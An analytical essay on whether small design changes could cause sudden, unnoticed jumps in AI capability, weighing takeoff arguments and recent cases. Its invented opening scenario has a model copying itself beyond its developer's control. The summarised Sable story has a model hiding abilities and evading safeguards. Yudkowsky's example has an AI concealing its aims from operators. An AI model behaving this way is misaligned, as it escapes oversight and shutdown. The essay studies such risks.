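# Sudden, unnoticed jumps in AI capability from small design changes

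## What is the scenario, and what must be true for it to happen?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed a scenario in which a minor change to how developers build or train an AI system makes it far more capable, and the people responsible for it find out too late to act. This is a special case of a broader worry about sudden progress in AI, and it requires more to go wrong, since a small change must have a large effect and the people in charge must also fail to notice in time. Parts of the idea date from the 1960s, but it has become less abstract lately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, so a more capable system would start working on its own successors almost at once.

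In a hypothetical case, a company trains language models, which are programs that produce text, computer code and instructions to other software. In March, one of its engineers changes a few lines of the training code so that the model gets credit for useful early steps in a long task as well as for the final answer. The change takes an afternoon. The next model scores 96% on the company's standard tests, an unsurprising gain over its predecessor's 94%, and the staff put it to work on their own research. The new model also happens to be very good at carrying out research projects that last for weeks, which the tests never covered. Within a month, copies of it have found several ways to train a better successor, but the staff attribute the good quarter to a new batch of chips. An outside evaluator is the first to work out what has happened, in June. By then the newest model has copied itself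 to machines that the company does not control, and switching off the company's own servers no longer stops it.

### What developers change when they change a model

A language model is a long calculation that predicts the next piece of text. It turns the text it is given into numbers, then multiplies and adds them in many stages. The architecture determines what the stages are, what order they run in, and what each one passes to the next. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the calculation that hold what the model has learned, and a large model has billions of them or more.

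Training sets the model's parameters. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts whole tasks, a scoring program grades the attempts, and the parameters shift towards whatever earned a good grade. The engineer in the invented case changed this grading.

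All this takes computing power. Developers buy specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and time on them. The most advanced training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The finished model runs inside a harness, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

In this scenario, a small change is one that takes little code, computing power or research effort, however large its effect. A new grading rule, a rearranged stage in the architecture, or a harness that lets the model keep notes between sessions can be a small change. Using ten times as many chips is not small, and neither is a research programme that occupies a laboratory for years. Ideas that took a decade to find but only ten lines to write down are harder to classify, because finding them took a lot of effort but copying them takes little.

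A design change that costs little tends to get less oversight. Building a data centre requires budgets, contracts and meetings, which give people chances to ask what it will do, whereas a ten-line edit can go through without any of these. Some changes also take effect faster than others. A new harness works the same day on an existing model, but a new architecture needs a fresh training run, which gives staff weeks in which they could test the partly trained model.

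### Four claims

The scenario breaks down into four claims, and it needs all of them:

1. A small change can cause a large jump in capability.
2. Capability then keeps rising quickly.
3. The overseers learn of it late.
4. They cannot act in the time left.

A capability jump is a gain much larger than the previous trend would have produced in the same time. The overseers are the people whose job is to know what a system can do: the developer's staff, outside evaluators and public authorities.

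The scenario is much less serious if capability stops growing after the jump. The company would have a surprisingly good research assistant and months to notice how good it was. The jump becomes an emergency because it could lead to an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They single out software as the likely route in the near term because developers can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware takes time to manufacture.

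The same paper gives two reasons why discovery could come late. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so a good deal of automation could happen before anyone outside sees it. And as people do less of the research themselves, they may lose both the skill and the opportunity to spot a problem. Acting in time could also be hard. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that larger jumps from one released model to the next would take away society's chance to learn from the harmful effects of moderately powerful systems.

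The claims partly conflict. A bigger jump leaves less time to respond, but it is also harder to miss, and people would probably notice if a model suddenly began finishing month-long projects. For the jump to go unnoticed, either the tests must not cover the new ability, people must explain it away, or the system must conceal it.

### The timing condition

The claims about late discovery and insufficient time come down to one inequality. Let L be the detection lag, the time between a change in what a system can do and the moment an overseer knows of it. Let R be the response time, which is how long that overseer then needs to decide and act. Let T be the time from the same change until the system is beyond correction, meaning that nobody can any longer stop it, retrain it or withdraw it. The overseers are too late if

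L + R > T.

Here is an example in which every number is invented. A developer tests its models every 30 days, and the results take 5 days to arrive. Confirming a worrying result, agreeing on what to do and rolling the model back take another 14 days. The system is beyond correction 40 days after the jump. If the jump comes just after a round of testing, the developer waits 30 days for the next one, and L + R is 30 + 5 + 14 = 49 days: too late by nine. If it comes just before a round, the sum is 19 days and there are three weeks to spare. The developer fails whenever the wait for the next test exceeds 21 days, which for a jump at a random moment happens 30% of the time. (This assumes that the tests catch the jump at all.)

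Daily tests would remove the danger in this example, since the total could then never exceed 20 days. But if T were 18 days, the developer would be too late even if the test fell on the day of the jump, because results and response together take 19. Only faster results or a faster response would help. In the extreme case, the jump itself puts the system beyond correction. T is then zero, and only what the overseers knew beforehand can help them. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes the extreme version as AI powerful enough to take control of the world before any human can react.

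Each overseer has its own L and R. An engineer may notice the jump within a day but have no authority to halt anything, while a regulator with that authority may be the last to hear about it. T depends mostly on how fast capability grows after the jump, which takes some equations to work out. If growth stalls, T may be infinite, and then even a very slow overseer can respond in time.

### Jumps, trends and underrated results

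Fast progress need not involve a jump. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every four months. It rises eightfold in a year, but the growth is steady and can be predicted by extending the trend. If the measure instead rises eightfold in one week, a year's progress has happened in that week. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such cases, would call this a discontinuity of about one year.

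The inequality can hold in either case, because a steep trend can also move faster than a slow institution can respond. But when the trend is steady, a regulator can rely on a forecast instead of detection and start preparing before the test results come in. That isn't possible with a jump, which is one reason Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk, have argued at length over whether to expect one.

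A jump can go unnoticed because nobody sees it, or because people see it but underrate it. Nobody will see it if no test covers the new ability or nobody runs one that does. People may also see a higher score but attribute it to something else, such as noise, test questions that leaked into the training data, or new chips. Both problems lengthen the detection lag, because people can know that a score went up without knowing what the system can do. More tests help with an unseen jump but do little if staff already discount the tests they have.

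### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument supports only the claim of continued rapid growth. Good did not expect a small design change to start the process, because he wrote in the abstract that designers first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. In his famous passage, people are also aware of the machine. He opened the paper by writing that human survival depends on building one early, and he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

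Yudkowsky (2006) suggests that self-improving AI may have a threshold at which a small change turns slow, steady progress by researchers into a leap. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the chapter drafted that year and published in an Oxford University Press volume in 2008, draws its main comparison with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team assembled in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction sustained itself depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away at a k of 0.9994 but grows by itself at 1.0006, and the team crossed the threshold by pulling a control rod out another twelve inches.

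The reactor illustrates a small change followed by rapid growth, but it is a poor example of people failing to notice. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, he had control rods ready and instruments running, and everyone in the room knew what was happening. Yudkowsky's examples of inattentive people come from other parts of the chapter, and they mostly involve people underrating an AI they can see. Some conclude too early that they understand AI. Others build something and care too little what it does, because they do not think it is powerful enough to hurt them. He also imagines observers who class every AI below human level as "dumb" and then watch one cross the whole human range in about a month, although he doubted that exact version because he did not expect the growth to be so even. His practical advice was stricter than his examples.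 He wrote that a safety method should not rely on the programmers' ability to monitor or rewrite the AI against its will, which means planning for a T of zero in the terms used above.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats speed as the central variable. In it, slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days, which leaves no time to deliberate. A looser usage, in which fast means days to months and slow means years, fits the present debate better. One of Bostrom's arguments comes close to the small-change scenario. As quoted in a sceptical forum essay, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), it holds that if "one key insight long eludes programmers", the final breakthrough might carry AI from below human level to radically above it. Such an insight takes a field years to find and only the last step is easy, but that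 step is the one that matters to overseers.

Another of Bostrom's arguments concerns a system with two subsystems, one of which improves rapidly but adds nothing to overall performance until it passes a threshold. The *Critique* objects that this assumes the rapid improvement it is supposed to establish. That objection seems right if the example is meant to show that progress would be fast, but the example still describes well how an overseer could be fooled, since a test of overall performance would not detect the subsystem's improvement until it passed the threshold.

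The most detailed version of the scenario is a fictional story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, about a company called Galvanic and its new model, Sable. AI in Context sets out the relevant passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the story with AI in Context's video retelling. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. The parallel technique is part of a new training method, and nobody knows in advance what the method will produce. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours, during which it produces over a trillion of these lists. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

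The method is new and the run is vast, so the story does not support the claim that a small change could do the same. The story is much more specific about how people fail to notice. Galvanic has half a dozen safeguards, which its staff validated on earlier models. When Sable's thinking drifts into something like a language of its own, the safeguard that should raise the alarm does not go off. Later Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. People notice late because the detector works only on the older models and because Sable deliberately hides what it can do.

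A critical forum comment, *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity*, finds the set-up unrealistic. A real company would first scale up a version of the parallel technique that works only a little, whereas Galvanic makes no serious effort to measure what Sable can do, even at small scale. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* admits that Galvanic is careless partly because that was easier to write, but argues that real companies already scale up their models without knowing where the critical thresholds lie. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* adds that the scenario was chosen to be especially slow, and that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself. These replies answer the charge of unrealistic carelessness better than the charge of discontinuity, since small trials of the parallel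 technique would probably have given Galvanic some idea of how capability would rise with scale.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the site, comes closest to describing a small design change that could cause such a jump. It suggests that weak long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI systems back, and that something may "click" once developers fix those faults. The scenario also requires the last missing piece to be easy to add, which is a separate question.

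## Why might one small change be enough?

A few lines of code contain very little, so if they make a system far more capable, most of the new ability must come from something already in place. That could be a nearly complete set of parts, a process of self-improvement that has so far always slowed to a stop, or a stock of chips and data that existing methods use inefficiently. People who expect such a jump often cite human evolution, which produced our brains only a few million years after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Much of the dispute is about what that example proves.

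### Where the extra capability could come from

A missing component matters most when the other components are worth little without it. Suppose an AI researcher needs five abilities to finish a project, and its chance of finishing is the product of its success rates at all five. Four of the rates are 0.9, and the fifth, remembering what it learned last week, is 0.05. It finishes about 3% of its projects. Raise the fifth rate to 0.9 and it finishes 59%, an eighteenfold gain from one repair. If its performance were the average of the five rates, the same repair would lift it from 0.73 to 0.90, which is a good result but hardly a jump. (All these numbers are invented.)

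Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in 2021 which of these pictures fits AI. Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the intelligence of a system with all 20. He imagined building a mind from parts that chimpanzees already have, such as perception, a library of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and then adding reflection. But developers who can see that memory is limiting the whole system will work on memory, and they will probably get it to 0.1 and 0.3 before 0.9. The gain comes as a jump only if the part starts working all at once, or if nobody knew it was missing.

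A slight gain can also matter because it lets a system sustain its own improvement. Suppose each gain in capability allows the system to find a further gain k times as large. A first gain of 1 then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k),

as long as k is below 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit. A modest improvement in how well AI does research could therefore take k from 0.99 to 1.01, across the same kind of threshold as in Fermi's reactor.

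Christiano answered that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. The sum partly supports him. At a k of 0.9, the system already multiplies every gain by ten, and its developers would surely notice. Growth just above the threshold is also slow at first. At a k of 1.01, the gain per round takes about 70 rounds to double. Whether that is alarming depends on the generation time, which is how long an improved AI takes to help build the next one. Seventy one-minute rounds take just over an hour, but seventy one-month rounds take almost six years. Yudkowsky thinks AI could go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month or even an hour, whereas he reads Christiano as assuming about five years.

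Some thresholds depend on a system's surroundings. A boat can improve steadily for years before it is able to reach the next island. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that can conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious because it expects them to catch it, whereas an AI that can conceal everything is free to act. A slight improvement in concealment can therefore change the AI's behaviour completely, which is a problem for overseers who judge a system by what it has done so far.

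The third possible source is unused resources, called an overhang. Imagine a company with enough chips to run 1,000 copies of its model. If an engineer finds a way to do the same work with a hundredth of the computing power, the company can run 100,000 copies that same afternoon without buying more chips. A better learning method could exploit existing data in the same way. An overhang could also form if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities. If they then one day became willing, all the delayed progress could arrive together. Even Christiano, who generally expects gradual progress, thinks a sudden takeoff would be very likely in that case.

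But copying alone does not produce a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a review of eleven arguments for a sudden leap, compares AI with a new audio player. Anyone can install the new player on millions of machines at once, but little changes because each machine already has one that is only slightly worse. The same would apply if software for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level ability across the board) appeared on chips that were already running something almost as good. An overhang makes a jump bigger, but it does not supply the better method.

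### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes makes the fullest recent case for such a method in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise to superintelligence, by which Byrnes means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. He assumes, without defending the claim in the essay, that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that companies compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. He expects somebody eventually to find a learning method that has the core.

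Byrnes takes the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, as proof that a very different learning algorithm exists. He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts in a random state, with about 100 million repeating units of six or so layers each. After learning, it handles vision, language, movement and scientific reasoning. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the layers work. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into software that does what the cortex does. So far there are only toy simulations, and Byrnes concludes that the algorithm has yet to be discovered.

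Byrnes also offers an argument about the whole brain for readers who doubt this account of the cortex. The brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome, which is rather small, and evolution had little time to alter it after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people with that same unmodified design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes infers that a compact method can be general enough to master fields its designer never considered. A person steering a new remote-controlled robot improves rapidly within a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. He expects one AI design to learn new skills in the same way, so its discovery would bring abilities in many fields at once.

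Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU would be enough both to train human-level AI and to run it at human speed. He bases this on his views about what the brain computes, which he sets out elsewhere. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computing power developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, his reference point, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and to train a system from scratch to adult human level in perhaps a couple of weeks.

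Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive that suggests AGI, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence. Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models.

His reason is that the systems learn differently. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful early but helps less as they approach the limit of what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding more or less from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Until it gets there, language models are better at everything it does, and hardly anyone pays attention to it. He thinks anything that could block it from superintelligence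 would already have blocked it from reaching human understanding. Once it reaches human level, its developers can add more artificial neurons, run it faster, make copies and merge what the copies have learned.

In calendar time, this gives between zero and two years. At the short end, a single training run carries the system past both marks within the same week. Byrnes explains the speed with a formula of Bostrom's:

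rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system.

In forecasts based on language models, takeoff is fast because AIs doing research add enough effort to more than offset the rising difficulty of progress. Byrnes also expects a fast takeoff, but because he thinks making progress won't be very difficult. His argument doesn't require AI to improve itself, although he expects that this could shorten the final stage.

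If Byrnes is right, overseers would have very little to watch. Before the jump, the method would be an obscure research topic with a few niche uses, and its developers might reach superintelligence while still testing it, before using it even internally. Tens of thousands of groups could afford the training, so knowing where the large data centres are would help only a little. Tests could mislead, because a system that keeps learning may fail a test and work out the answer later. A leading group that kept its method secret could deliberately slow down, but he thinks this would realistically gain only months.

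Byrnes's estimate depends heavily on its starting point. He counts from when the method first looks relevant to AGI and leaves out the earlier decades of neuroscience and toy models. The change is small only in the sense that it is the last step of a long search, like Bostrom's elusive key insight. That would be enough for the scenario, but it doesn't follow that changing a few lines of code in a present-day language model could produce the same leap.

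### How far the evolutionary evidence reaches

The genome argument limits the length of the recipe for a brain. A short recipe can still be hard to find, as Byrnes himself insists. Mathematicians have been looking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for generations, and the proof may turn out to be elegant. A short recipe can also have many separate steps. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the genome has ample room for, say, 20 different innovations, each of which might take researchers a long time to work out and might make AI somewhat smarter.

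Evolution gives some reason to expect a partial copy of the brain's algorithm to be partly intelligent. It works by local search, keeping changes that help at the time, so most parts of the algorithm were probably useful when they first appeared. Another commenter replied that engineers need not follow evolution's order. Early steam engines worked, and people improved them bit by bit, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. I find neither point decisive, though local search does count against the idea that the brain's method is useless until it is complete.

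Humans split from chimpanzees only a short time ago, but Christiano argues that AI progress should be smoother than this suggests. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and chimpanzees are useless at building reactors because they were never selected for it. AI developers do want useful systems, so they will make them more useful as early as they can. Yudkowsky objects that this explains why AI might differ from evolution but doesn't show how AI capability would grow over time. He thinks the human case still proves that a small addition to a design can enormously extend what it can do, because natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that criticises Christiano's answer, calls the arguments speculative and reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

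Christiano's answer also allows for an unnoticed jump. He grants that features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. It is therefore reasonable to expect smooth progress in the abilities that developers measure and sell, but much less so in the rest. At the invented company with the altered grading rule, nobody had been trying to develop the ability to carry out research projects that last for weeks, or testing for it.

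Another view is that culture explains most of human success. AI Impacts doubts that individual humans are vastly more intelligent than other apes, and suggests that the difference may lie in groups sharing innovations through language. This view fits the fact that people had modern brains long before anyone farmed. A change to the brain may at first have done little except let knowledge build up, which took thousands of generations.

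This weakens the claim that a better brain brings immediate power, but a small change may still have made culture possible. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* infers that if simple changes made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, simple changes might do something similar for neural networks. Byrnes, in arguing against imitation learning, cites children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created a new sign language, which shows that brains can produce culture as well as absorb it. An AI with that ability would not need thousands of generations, because it could start from everything people have already written down. But language models have already absorbed much of that text, so some of the gain from culture may already have happened.

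### Would a worse version come first?

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely valuable system, someone will build a worse one that is still worth a lot. Its profits attract investment, and competitors use up the easy improvements, so it becomes hard for anyone to leap ahead. If some prototype could undergo runaway improvement in a day, he argues, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have done so first.

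Yudkowsky asks where these forerunners are in other cases. He knows of no company with 95% of Amazon's ideas that now has 10% of its market value, and no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin with a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend in computer Go even though, by his account, it contained little that was new. Christiano replies that individual programmers wrote Go programs until a large laboratory took over. He estimates that the resulting jump was worth a few years of progress, and he doesn't expect a repeat in a field where companies already spend as much as they can.

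Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to discussing the small-change scenario in a brief exchange about batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between the stages of a neural network. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that only starts working once somebody tells its builders about a trick like this. Christiano agreed that this will happen all the time to individual projects, but not to the most advanced ones, whose builders have already found the easy tricks. A small change can therefore help a weaker system catch up, but the scenario requires one that moves a system beyond the most advanced existing ones.

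One small change might be enough if it involves a neglected method. Christiano accepts that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them, and that a new method can overtake the leading one if it is improving faster. Whether progress jumps then depends on when people switch. If they switch while the new method is still slightly worse, the transition is gradual, but if they wait until it is far better, there is a leap. Christiano thinks they will probably switch early. Yudkowsky doubts that an early version of a technology would necessarily make money, because regulation keeps many useful inventions off the market. In his example, a company has the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would not have approved it until a few years after the same technology ended the world.

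Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in potentially very profitable technologies are rare. His counterexamples are inventions that arguably could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. They show that people can overlook a simple and valuable idea for years, although wheels made suitcases only somewhat better.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* raises a more specific objection. The first working version of a brain-like method would be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain to match top experts. Nobody could run that on a gaming GPU, but a company with a huge cluster could. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger machine more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on one GPU. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, closing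 the 1,000-fold gap would take three years. Closing it in Byrnes's two years would require efficiency to improve about 32-fold a year. Overseers would also be better placed, because the first powerful version would appear at a large company that they already watch.

The same commenter doubts that a simple core would take little work to develop. The core of a modern language model could be explained in thirty pages, the commenter writes, but took many years of research to reach. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human skill. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from the level of a skilled player to strongly superhuman. That is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations of human skill, or 2 to 4 for every tenfold increase in computing power. For AI at the level of top human experts, the commenter expects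 only about 1.2 per tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take almost 40,000 times as much computing power, more than any laboratory could add within a week.

Byrnes's best reply is that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck, and he cannot think of one. It would have to let the method do impressive things yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He expects researchers to pick up the easy efficiency gains while the method still looks irrelevant. If they get stuck later, he thinks they can learn what tricks the brain uses from some 100,000 neuroscience papers. The commenter answers that efficiency itself is the bottleneck. The two disagree about how large a gain a single change can bring, and real changes to AI systems provide some evidence on this. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that the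 long record of improvements in language models is a poor guide, because it reflects those models' dependence on data and computing power.

They also disagree about whether developers could combine the new method with language models. The commenter thinks they could train a brain-like system partly by imitation, which would make it useful earlier and its rise in capability more gradual. Byrnes suspects that imitation would get in the way, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and would understand less if she just repeated it. He compares language models to the older Go programs and the coming method to AlphaGo. The commenter points out that by this analogy, language models would automate much human work before the new method arrived, which is not the world Byrnes describes. Byrnes had expected language models to remain research tools, like a search engine or a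 code library. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so his expectation looks too low, although running a research programme takes more than writing code.

Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, still gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff lasting many months could fail that test, so one in three is not his probability of an overnight leap, let alone one caused by a small change.

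### Why AI Impacts was not persuaded

AI Impacts finds that jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare across technology, so an argument for one near human-level AI has to show that AI is unusual. None of the eleven arguments convinced the group, though it considers the question open. Several fail because they describe something common in technology, and if it caused large jumps, those would be common too. Feedback loops, for example, are common but seldom lead to runaway growth. New kinds of systems also often turn out to be far better in some respects than the ones they replace. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to sell, it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles.

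The argument that intelligence comes from a single simple algorithm is closest to Byrnes's. AI Impacts would find it compelling if there were a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes's argument from the cortex and the genome is a serious attempt to meet the first condition, but he offers little more than a handful of examples for the second.

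Larger brains may have made humans much more capable than other apes, and more hardware might do the same for AI, but probably not in a sudden jump. If hardware helps that much, developers will already be using a great deal of it by the time they approach human level. A new algorithm could suddenly make extra hardware far more useful, but then the algorithm would be the source of the jump.

AI Impacts also considers whether AGI might "start high", as the first aeroplane did in width, since nobody built a flying machine an atom wide before building one 40 feet wide. It answers that important new abilities almost always improve on something people could already do and measure, such as turning resources into profit. There is also no single point at which AI begins to compete with humans, because people differ widely in skill and the comparison differs for every task.

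The group argues on economic grounds that a threshold in value would not produce a great leap in value for money. Suppose a gun were a hundred times more useful if its bullets travelled at just over 500 metres per second instead of just under. Manufacturers whose guns reach only 100 metres per second would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. The speed of guns might jump, but their price would rise steeply too. This argument works only if manufacturers know about the threshold. They would not pay extra for an improvement whose effect they did not foresee, such as a ten-line change that turns out to matter enormously.

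## How much have small changes improved AI systems so far?

Several small changes have each doubled a test score, and another raised one fivefold. In most of these cases, the change brought out abilities the model had already gained from an expensive training run, and it had a much smaller effect on broad measures of capability. The changes that improved language models most over the past decade were to the architecture and the training recipe, and they mainly benefited developers with a lot of computing power.

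People usually measure the older changes below by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power the old method needs to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates this gain for the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, and for Chinchilla, a corrected rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. For the newer changes, the evidence is test scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained models on a single maths problem. The ARC Prize Foundation reports the most recent case in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

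| Change | How small it was | Before and after | How long the gain had been available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017, history) | A new architecture, which needs a fresh training run | The same result for about 1/77 of the computing power at 2017 scale (extrapolated) | Unclear: the gain grows with scale, so there was less to find in earlier years |
| Step-by-step prompting (2022, history) | One sentence added to the prompt | Substantially better results on complex problems | Since the first models that respond to it |
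| Chinchilla balance (2022, history) | A different split of the same budget | The same result for about 1/3.7 of the computing power at 2023 scale (extrapolated) | About two years, since the mistaken rule of 2020 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (R1-Zero, 2025) | A simple grading rule and 101,000 GPU-hours | 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a school maths competition | About a month after the base model's release, though OpenAI already had a similar system |
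| Training on a single example (2025) | One problem and about two million attempts at it | 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems | No delay: the model's own developers had a version that scored 73.4% |
| A different harness (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | No change to the model | 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | No delay: ARC Prize published both scores on the same day |

The harness case is the easiest to interpret, because the model's parameters were identical in both runs. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the material available to a model during a long task. A tester who used only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what the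 model could do on this test. This risk is why safety testers worry about elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform at its best. A harness that suits one test may still add little on others.

### How practice on checkable answers works

After its first round of training, a language model has absorbed a lot of mathematics, but only by learning to continue text. DeepSeek trained such a model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with one correct result and coding tasks with test cases. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning and answer between the right markers. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions, and the grading did not specify how it should reason.

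For each question, the model writes 16 answers. The training program gives each of them an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then makes every word choice slightly more likely in the right answers and slightly less likely in the wrong ones. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from that question. Two further terms in the formula limit how much the model changes in one step and how far it drifts from a recent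 version of itself.

So the method only works on a model that already succeeds sometimes. If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, only 1.6% of groups will, and nearly all the computing power is wasted. DeepSeek concluded that the base model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning. Its training text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

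The base model scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 at the start of training and 77.9% after 10,400 steps. DeepSeek had first reported 71.0%, the figure given in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result. Part of the gain came from doubling the maximum answer length, which DeepSeek had set at 32,768 tokens (word pieces) for the first 8,200 steps. The score and the length of the answers both jumped when the limit changed.

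The run used 512 chips for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the base model's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours. The extra training took less than 4% of that. These figures exclude salaries and most of the earlier experiments. DeepSeek moved to the large model only after promising results on one with 30 billion parameters, so its staff were looking for this improvement and had some warning of it.

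R1-Zero also did not overtake the leader, OpenAI's o1, which scored 79.2% on the same competition in DeepSeek's comparison. This fits Christiano's view that simple tricks mostly help weaker projects catch up, though OpenAI must have made a comparable gain first.

The same recipe did less for a smaller model. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 when trained this way, but 72.6% when trained instead on solutions written by R1, DeepSeek's finished system. DeepSeek suggested that small models might not get as far by practice alone. But within months, Xiaomi had trained its own 7-billion-parameter base model to 56.4% by practice alone. A model's earlier training seems to matter a good deal, as well as its size.

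### What one maths problem taught a model

Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen maths model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single problem. They filled each batch with copies of the problem, so the model attempted it 1,024 times per step. After 2,000 steps, the model's average score on six maths tests had risen from 17.6% to 35.7%, almost exactly the score achieved by training on 1,209 problems.

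One of the best training examples was a question about wind pressure on a sail. Its answer key was slightly wrong, giving 12.8 miles per hour when the correct value rounds to 12.7. The model already produced 12.7 in more than half of its attempts before training, so the problem can't have taught it much mathematics.

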